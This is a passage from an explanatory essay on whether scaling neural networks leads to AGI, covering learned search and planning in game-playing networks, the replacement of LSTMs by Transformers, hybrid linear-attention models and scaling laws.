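The function tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. W covers changes that happen whatever the agent does, and each action has its own matrix Wₐ. The network repeats this calculation for every sequence of actions up to a preset depth, estimates the value of each end point, and combines the values back to the start. At each fork, TreeQN takes an average of the branch values weighted by softmax, whereas ordinary search would keep only the best. Branches worth 2 and 0 combine to about 1.76 instead of 2. This lets gradient descent adjust the network's weights along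 every branch, not just the best one.

TreeQN shows that a kind of tree search can be built from ordinary network arithmetic, and it beat comparable networks without a tree on a box-pushing task and several Atari games. But Farquhar and colleagues chose the shape and depth of the tree, so search did not have to arise from gradient descent. TreeQN also expands every branch, so with four actions, a tree of depth 10 would have more than a million end points. AlphaZero instead concentrates on promising branches.

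gwern's other reply was that a network may not need a tree at all. Distillation means training a network to reproduce the answers of a slower system, and AlphaZero's network does this whenever it learns to predict the visit counts. gwern thought that search mostly catches the network's occasional blind spots. A larger MuZero could therefore match the original without searching, gwern bet, given "another order or three of compute".

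### What MuZero loses without search

Another commenter objected that the MuZero paper never tests the program at chess or Go without search, and pointed to results on a small 9×9 Go board in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020). The results support the objection. MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a bot that plays at a strong amateur level, when it ran 150 simulations per move. Agents trained with search but playing without it won 40%. This is a drop of roughly 235 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

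The networks with and without search were the same size, however, so the experiment did not test gwern's bet on a larger network. Go was also one of only two tasks, out of eight, that depended strongly on search during play; the other was a control task called Acrobot. Across all eight, agents that searched only during training reached a median of 90% of full MuZero's score. Search mattered more in training, since a variant that looked just one step ahead throughout reached a median of only 47%.

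Hamrick and colleagues also found that search is of little use without a good network. When they gave trained agents a perfect simulator and a plain breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, performance collapsed. The search relied on value estimates that were unreliable for moves the agents rarely made.

### Replacing search with training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off that gwern had in mind. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and tested versions from different stages of training with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a model to play equally well with about 15 times less compute during play, down to a single evaluation. At that rate, a model needs about 34 times as much training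 compute to play as well without search as it did with a 64-position search. That is a large increase, but developers train the model only once, whereas search uses extra compute on every move.

The commenter who raised the Go results doubted that this finding applied to networks without search. The doubt has some basis, because all of Jones's models used a 64-position search throughout training, so more training also gave them more searches to learn from.

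Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, separated the search from the network more cleanly. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion moves. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each move, a total of about 8,864 days of computing if done one move at a time. They then trained a 270-million-parameter Transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the Transformer rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without exploring what might follow.

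| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

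Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the Transformer's training data, so memorisation cannot explain its score. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that training such a Transformer with a loss function that gives partial credit for nearly correct win estimates helped it catch up with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search on puzzles.

On the chess site Lichess, the Transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, but only 2299 against bots. The gap may be partly because humans often resign lost positions. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The program also used some search. It tended to drift between different ways of winning, so when it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, Ruoss and colleagues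 had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.

The Transformer remained about 400 points weaker than its teacher, and with the number of parameters held fixed, adding layers stopped helping at around 16. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether more scale would close the gap. They report that a better-designed chess Transformer, from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, beats theirs at a similar size with less computation. But the top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 on a computer-chess list in April 2026, on a scale that is not comparable with Lichess ratings.

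These results support gwern's view of what it takes to play well without search, though not of what it takes to match the strongest search. They offer less support for gwern's view of where the skill comes from, because AlphaZero and Leela learned from their own searches and the Transformer learned from Stockfish's, so the knowledge still came from search in each case.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

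A network that answers in one pass might recognise good moves by their appearance, or it might look ahead within that pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of look-ahead in a version of Leela's network, a Transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

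One test replaced the activations on a single square with those from a slightly altered position. The important squares included the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the second move or the alteration, the largest effect was less than a third as big, measured in log odds. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that predicts information from a network's activations. It identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network.

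The tests followed a single line of play, so they did not show whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then "forget", and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

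The Leela network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier model. Jenner and colleagues therefore show that a Transformer can learn to look ahead when its training examples come from search, but they do not show that it would learn this without such examples.

### A planner that nobody programmed

The puzzle game Sokoban provides better evidence on discovery. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, with no search to copy and no separate model of the game. The network runs a stack of three LSTM layers three times before each move. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights around every square of the grid.

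After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a version of TreeQN that outputs move probabilities, solved 57%. Built-in planning did help at first on the simpler task of finding paths through a grid. After a million steps, a network designed for planning solved 80% of mazes and the generic network solved 30%, but after ten million steps the generic network led by 99% to 97%. gwern later described the same pattern more generally, writing that systems with hand-built structure learn quickly and then level off.

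The Sokoban network also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this effect appeared within the first 70 million training steps. Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the route the network predicted for each box. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and changed when they ran into problems. The researchers then altered the network's activations to make it follow a longer route than it otherwise would. Altering the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1%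 for random alterations of similar size.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism to particular weights. The network stores its plan in grids of activations. In some, a high number on a square means "push the box on this square to the right". Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Erasing the long-term contents of the 59 grids that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

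The researchers also used this account to change what the network could do. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. The explanation is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the grids. However, they found the same main features in four other networks trained separately.

### What this means for the slowdown claim

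Byrnes's guess of a millionfold slowdown was wrong for planning in these games because it assumed that a network would have to copy a conventional search step by step. The Sokoban network instead learned a parallel search suited to the operations it can do quickly, which takes nine layers of computation per move. Imitating AlphaZero's exact tree might still be hopelessly slow, but a network can plan well without doing so.

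Byrnes later substituted a narrower claim, that any particular architecture handles some kinds of processing badly, and this is better supported. When Guez and colleagues replaced the convolutional LSTMs with ordinary ones, the share of Sokoban levels solved fell from 99% to 74%. Both versions rely on weighted sums, so the drop came from how the network arranged them.

Learning to plan during training is a harder problem than doing the computation for planning once trained. Byrnes's post suggests that a model which jumps straight from problem to solution can probably be learned only by first working through many cases with a slower forward model, then training on the results. The post compares this to AlphaZero, and the chess networks also fit the description. The Sokoban network does not, because it learned to plan from rewards alone. But it needed a great deal of practice at one game, and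 its grid of activations matched the grid of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Language models can also explore alternatives in their chain of thought. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by trial and error, which learned to notice and correct its own mistakes as it wrote. But according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model was known as of April 2026 to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words.

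## How Transformers replaced LSTMs

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, was the usual neural network for text before the Transformer. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and had already replaced the LSTM in language modelling when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Most of the arithmetic in both networks is matrix multiplication, so the switch shows how much a new design can matter when the basic operation stays the same.

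### The LSTM, gate by gate

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, a memory c and an output y. For each new token xₜ it computes:

- a candidate to store: z = tanh(W_z xₜ + R_z yₜ₋₁ + b_z)
- an input gate: i = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i yₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- a forget gate: f = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f yₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- an output gate: o = σ(W_o xₜ + R_o yₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- the new memory: cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ z
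- the new output: yₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The W and R matrices hold learned weights, and each b is a list of learned constants. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *LSTM* (2015), a study of the network's variants, gives these equations with extra terms that make the gates also depend on the memory.

A gate value near 0 blocks an entry and a value near 1 lets it through. Suppose a memory entry is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is 0.8 and the input gate is 0.5. The new entry is 0.9×2 + 0.5×0.8 = 2.2. If the output gate is also 0.5, the network outputs 0.5×tanh(2.2), or about 0.49, and keeps the full 2.2 in memory. The original LSTM had no forget gate, so it always carried the old memory forward in full. Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, according to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*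 (2015).

The memory line made the LSTM trainable on long texts. In a plain recurrent network, the memory passes through a weight matrix and a squashing function at every step, and an error signal traced back over many steps tends to shrink towards zero. In an LSTM, the memory passes directly from one step to the next, scaled only by the forget gate. A gate held at 0.99 preserves 37% of an entry over 100 steps, while a gate held at 0.9 preserves less than 0.003%. Training can push the gate towards 1 wherever the information will matter later.

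Eight matrix multiplications make up nearly all of this computation. The rest is adding, multiplying entry by entry, and applying σ and tanh. An LSTM is therefore as much a "matrix-multiplication network" as a Transformer is, and its gates multiply functions of the input by one another, as attention does. The important difference is the order of the steps. A chip can compute the terms with W for every token at once, because they depend only on the tokens, but it can't start on a token's terms with R until it has finished the previous token.

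### From recurrence to attention

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French with two LSTMs. The first condensed the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second generated the French sentence from them. Five such systems working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, and the best system of the time scored 37.0.

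Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues did not have a complete explanation, but thought it helped because it put the first few English words close to their French counterparts, which gave training some short connections to start from. Training was also slow, taking about ten days. One GPU (a chip built for graphics that is good at parallel arithmetic) processed about 1,700 words a second, and dividing the network among eight GPUs raised this to only 6,300.

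The first LSTM used 8,000 numbers to represent a sentence, whether it had five words or fifty. In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio conjectured in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) that a fixed-length summary was a bottleneck for this kind of system. Their network could look back at the source sentence before writing each word and draw most heavily on the relevant parts. They added this mechanism, called attention, to a recurrent network, which still did the reading and writing.

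Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network in 2017 and kept the attention. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so they added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position. Their results on two standard translation tests were:

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training cost, German | Training cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM with attention) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
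| GNMT, several networks combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT was Google's own LSTM translator. The big Transformer, which trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, beat the combined GNMT networks on both tests, using about an eighth as many arithmetic operations in training for German and a forty-eighth as many for French. The base model scored lower than GNMT on French but used far fewer operations. Vaswani and colleagues estimated these operation counts from training time and chip speed, so the estimate would be too high for a network that left its chips idle.

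### A text of 1,000 tokens

To train on a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer has to take 1,000 steps in sequence. A chip can process several texts in parallel, but long texts use so much memory that few fit. A Transformer layer can process all 1,000 positions at once because the whole text is known during training. The network can therefore predict token 500 from tokens 1 to 499 without having to generate them first.

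The price is more arithmetic on long texts. For n tokens with d numbers each, attention takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer takes nd². With d = 512, the size of the base Transformer, and ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Tokens | Attention: operations | LSTM: operations | Attention: steps in sequence | LSTM: steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 26 million | a fixed number | 100 |
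| 1,000 | 512 million | 262 million | a fixed number | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 51 billion | 2.6 billion | a fixed number | 10,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, the attention layer does about twice as much arithmetic as the LSTM, but it still finishes much sooner on a chip that performs thousands of operations at a time. At 10,000 tokens, the attention layer does about 20 times as much arithmetic. Most sentences in translation are far shorter than 512 tokens, so in 2017 attention usually did less arithmetic than the LSTM and also ran faster.

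Attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In an LSTM processing a 1,000-token sequence, information from the first token has to survive 999 updates of the memory to affect the last one, and the error signal has to pass back through the same updates. In a Transformer, the last token can attend to the first directly.

Transformers lose their speed advantage when they generate text, because they then produce one token at a time, like an LSTM. A Transformer also has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token, so its storage and its work per token grow with the length of the text, while an LSTM's memory stays the same size. This growth mattered little for sentences, but it matters much more for models that read whole books or write very long chains of thought.

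### How the gap depends on scale

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers as general language models, training both on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens and matching them by number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. So the LSTM's weakness was in using a long context, as one would expect if its memory is the bottleneck. Changes within the Transformer had much less effect. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected performance.

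Matching by parameters leaves out the cost of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more computation an LSTM needs to reach the same log-perplexity, the average error of its next-token predictions. They assumed that 1.9 points of this error are unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a curve to the rest:

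avoidable error = A / Cᵃ

C is the training computation, A is a constant, and the exponent a was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Halving the avoidable error therefore takes about 1,700 times as much computation for Transformers and about 31,000 times as much for LSTMs.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reduce the avoidable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Extrapolating the curves gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and, for an older-style Transformer, 352 at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023. They also undid four later refinements to the Transformer, including changes to its normalisation and to the way it marks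 positions. This barely changed the scaling exponent (0.089 instead of 0.093), so the refinements saved roughly the same share of computation at every scale.

The figures for 2017 and 2023 are much less certain than the direction of the trend. The largest networks tested had 29 million parameters, and their training runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than a typical large run of 2023. The team estimated that all innovations together produced a 3,360-fold gain, but this ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which could have held it back. But all passages were 128 tokens long, which probably helped it, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind Transformers on tokens later in a passage.

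*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier given a far lower estimate. Its statistical analysis of 103 published Transformers and 127 other models put the Transformer's contribution at a factor of 7, or about 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same work. Some of this disagreement is expected if the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, because an average over models of many sizes would then depend on which models were sampled.

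### Did the better algorithm win, or the one that suited the chips?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example. Most of their components existed decades before they succeeded, but the processors of the time were badly suited to matrix multiplication. GPUs, originally developed for graphics, were much better at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

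Hardware can also put a design at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, use unusual steps such as "routing by agreement". Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that these ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and similar chips, which were optimised for matrix multiplication.

Hooker does not apply the idea of a hardware lottery to LSTMs, and they fit it only in part. Their arithmetic suited GPUs, but they had to process a sequence one step at a time, which limited parallel training. The chips of the day clearly helped shape the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues gave parallel training as a main reason for dropping recurrence, and they chose their version of attention partly for its speed. An older version, which scored each pair of positions with a small neural network, needs a similar amount of computation in theory, but theirs was much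 faster in practice because it could use highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

Running efficiently on parallel chips was not the Transformer's only advantage. ConvS2S also processed all positions in parallel, but on English-to-German translation it took about three times as much computation to train as the base Transformer and scored two BLEU points lower. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs by counting operations instead of hours, so the Transformer's lead in their experiment came from getting more out of each operation, not from leaving fewer chips idle.

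A subtler form of the lottery, in which Transformers benefited from getting more research attention, is harder to rule out. Once most researchers had moved to Transformers, they spent years finding good settings for them. Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs, and concede that an equally thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Hooker points out more generally that it is hard to test how an idea would have done on different hardware. The closest test came later, when researchers redesigned recurrent networks to suit the chips.

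### Recurrent networks built for parallel training

*xLSTM* (2024) introduced two new versions of the LSTM. One of them, the mLSTM, stores its memory as a matrix instead of a list. It also drops the R matrices, so its gates don't depend on the previous output and it can train on all positions in parallel.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM networks, made of mLSTM layers, with Transformers in the style of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. The comparison used 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation, xLSTM always reached a lower log-perplexity. Its advantage grew with the length of the text, because the computation an mLSTM needs rises only in proportion to length.

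When the xLSTM and the Transformer each used their computation in the best way, models of the same size performed about equally well. The xLSTM won because its layers needed less computation, so it could have more parameters for the same total. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and the comparison was with a plain Transformer, without later methods for reducing the computation attention needs. Average prediction error is also a weak test of whether a model can find one exact detail in a long document. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that recurrence was a dead end. The LSTM lost to the Transformer at least partly because of its particular form of recurrence.

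The redesign has a drawback, because it removes the R matrices. These let an LSTM's next update depend in a complicated way on its last output, which is useful for problems such as tracking shuffled cups. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any design as parallel as the Transformer will share its single-pass limits. If they are right, the mLSTM would have those limits too.

Another route to the same kind of network starts from attention. Without the softmax, the output of attention at position t is a sum over earlier positions j, and the terms can be regrouped:

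Σⱼ (qₜ · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ

The part in brackets on the right does not depend on the query, so the network can store it as a matrix S and add vₜkₜᵀ to it with each new token. This "linear attention" is therefore a recurrent network, as *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves in general. If keys and values have 128 entries each, S has 16,384 entries however long the text is. Ordinary attention would store 256 numbers per token, or 256 million for a text of a million tokens.

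Simply adding to S makes old and new entries blur together, so newer designs bring back gates. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first looks up what the memory already holds for the new key and then corrects it. In the form that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives, with the letters changed to match those above:

v̄ = S D k
new S = S D + β (v − v̄) kᵀ

D shrinks each part of the memory by its own factor between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly to write. If the memory returns 10 for some key of length 1 after this shrinking, and the new value for that key is 4, the memory will then return 7 with β = 0.5, or 4 with β = 1. D acts like an LSTM's forget gate, and β acts like its input gate. Unlike an LSTM, the network computes both from the current token without using its previous output, so a chip can merge the updates for a whole block of tokens, much as a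 series of cup swaps can be merged into one instruction. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, works the same way but shrinks the whole memory by one common factor.

### Hybrid models in use

Several designs of the early 2020s used no softmax attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size memory with a linear rule whose coefficients depend on the input. RWKV is another recurrent network, and Hyena uses very long convolutions. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that these models stayed below 15 billion parameters, and that their ability to use long texts was either limited or shown only on artificial tasks.

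Large models now more often combine attention with a fixed-size memory. Such a memory cannot hold every detail of a long text, so a hybrid model keeps ordinary attention in some layers for exact retrieval and uses a substitute that needs fewer computing resources in the rest. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how keeping more attention layers preserves precise matching but requires more resources, while replacing the wrong layers harms performance.

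Developers have converged on similar proportions. The design in *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's own paper, has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. In training runs on 1.4 trillion tokens, this mixture outperformed full attention on both short and long texts. Kimi K3, a much larger model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the developers of SGLang, which is software for running such models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for each layer of full attention, according to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median share of full-attention layers in seven hybrids from 2026 was one quarter.

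The exact form of the gates makes a measurable difference. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another three-to-one hybrid, replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02, and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the best models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token, and can read a million tokens. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ahead of the others it was compared with. According to the report, K3 also converts computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain reflects several changes, including better data and training methods, so it doesn't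 show how much the hybrid layers contributed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these are hybrids. OpenAI and Google have released smaller models that anyone can inspect, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. Both combine full attention with layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and the compute those layers need grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the companies' flagship models may be designed differently.

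### Module or replacement?

The reader who expected the first AGI to contain a GPT-like module was drawing an analogy to AlphaGo. DeepMind's engineers built AlphaGo's tree search around convolutional networks, and the reader doubted that the program would have worked nearly as well without them. The analogy doesn't quite fit later game programs, because the Leela chess engine kept its search but replaced its convolutional network with a Transformer.

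Language models offer better support for the reader's bet. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind K3, tested the model on programming by running it inside a separate program that let it work with files and tools. Today's coding agents generally have this structure, with a language model as the critical part of a larger system. But this doesn't show whether that part will still be a Transformer when the system reaches human level.

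Byrnes's example has aged unexpectedly. Neither GPT-3 nor K3 contains an LSTM, but about three quarters of K3's layers carry a gated memory from token to token, which was the LSTM's central idea. Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, then replaced them, and is now used alongside their descendants. In this history, researchers replaced whole architectures but kept reusing smaller ideas, such as gates, attention and memory matrices, in new combinations.

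All of those combinations use the same basic operations and are trained by gradient descent. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers greatly reduced the computation needed, by a factor that grows with scale, without adding any new basic operation. That makes it a precedent for position 3 or 4 on Byrnes's list. It is hard to reconcile with position 1, which holds that any deep network will do if it is large enough. By Gundlach and colleagues' curves, LSTMs would have kept improving but would soon have needed an absurd amount of computation. People also had to invent the Transformer because, as another reader of Byrnes's post observed, gradient descent cannot turn one architecture into another.

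Newer designs such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba roughly match Transformers without greatly surpassing them. Some defenders of scaling infer that the exact architecture matters little and that most gains come from scale. Beck and colleagues' finding that xLSTM and Transformers perform alike at equal size fits this view. Sceptics reply that if all of these designs share a ceiling, it might be a limit of the whole approach. Comparing these networks cannot settle the dispute, because they all multiply matrices and learn by predicting text.

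They also cannot rule out position 5, the view that AGI needs key steps of a different kind. Researchers mostly try designs that run fast on GPUs, and capsule networks show how hard it is to test other designs fairly. An algorithm built on other operations might therefore have lost so far even if it was better.

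## What scaling has delivered so far

Since 2017, developers have trained Transformers and related networks with far more text and computation. The results are the best evidence on whether scaling leads to AGI, but they are hard to interpret because developers also changed many other things.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

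Byrnes replied in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* that this doesn't mean every general method will work, since a method also needs a suitable learning algorithm, structure and training data. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method is also general and exploits computation, so the Bitter Lesson supports it as much as it supports Transformers. The lesson is evidence against hand-written rules and databases of facts, which Byrnes also considers an unlikely route to AGI, but it isn't a reason to prefer one general method over another.

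Supporters of scaling therefore need evidence about this method. They argue that larger networks trained on more text get better at predicting text, at a rate that can be forecast, and that better prediction has repeatedly brought abilities nobody trained for directly. They expect the remaining abilities to follow if the trend continues. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a "strong" version of this argument from a writer called lennart, in which "we only need to scale a specific architecture" and that architecture may already exist.

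### The scaling-law formula

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, together with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, or log-perplexity.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
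- A/N^α is the extra error from having a finite network. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error from having finite data, with B and β playing the same roles.

The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both by ten gives:

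| Part of the loss | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| From finite size (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| From finite data (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total (L) | 1.936 | 1.814 |

Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so this step takes a hundred times as much. The avoidable error falls by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The curve has no point at which progress stops, but each further halving would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

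These constants describe DeepMind's text, tokens and training recipe of 2022, and a developer with better data or a better design gets a different curve. On a curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to much smaller Transformers, halving the avoidable error took about 1,700 times as much computation, compared with a hundred times on DeepMind's curve. Within limits, a scaling law predicts what happens when a developer enlarges one fixed recipe. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but also cites cases where simple ones break down.

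### Why loss does not predict abilities

The formula predicts the average loss over all tokens, but an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%. This would greatly improve its reasoning, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0001 × ln 90, or about 0.00045. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

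Long tasks make the connection even less regular. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37%. A modest and predictable improvement per step can therefore look like a new skill that appeared suddenly, and the number of steps determines when that happens.

A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show whether larger models will gain a particular ability that current ones lack. A sceptic who names something current models can't do needs a separate argument that larger ones won't be able to do it.

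### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a network after pretraining, before the training that turns it into an assistant. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes pretraining as building a compressor and argues that progress in compression is the key to understanding advances in AI. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

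OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Pachocki as saying that a later model scored about 0.76 and "started producing groundbreaking results" when OpenAI gave it open mathematics problems.

Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which deep-learning software normally computes with natural logarithms, so the base is almost certainly e, about 2.718.

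| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| Later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Resolving open mathematics problems |

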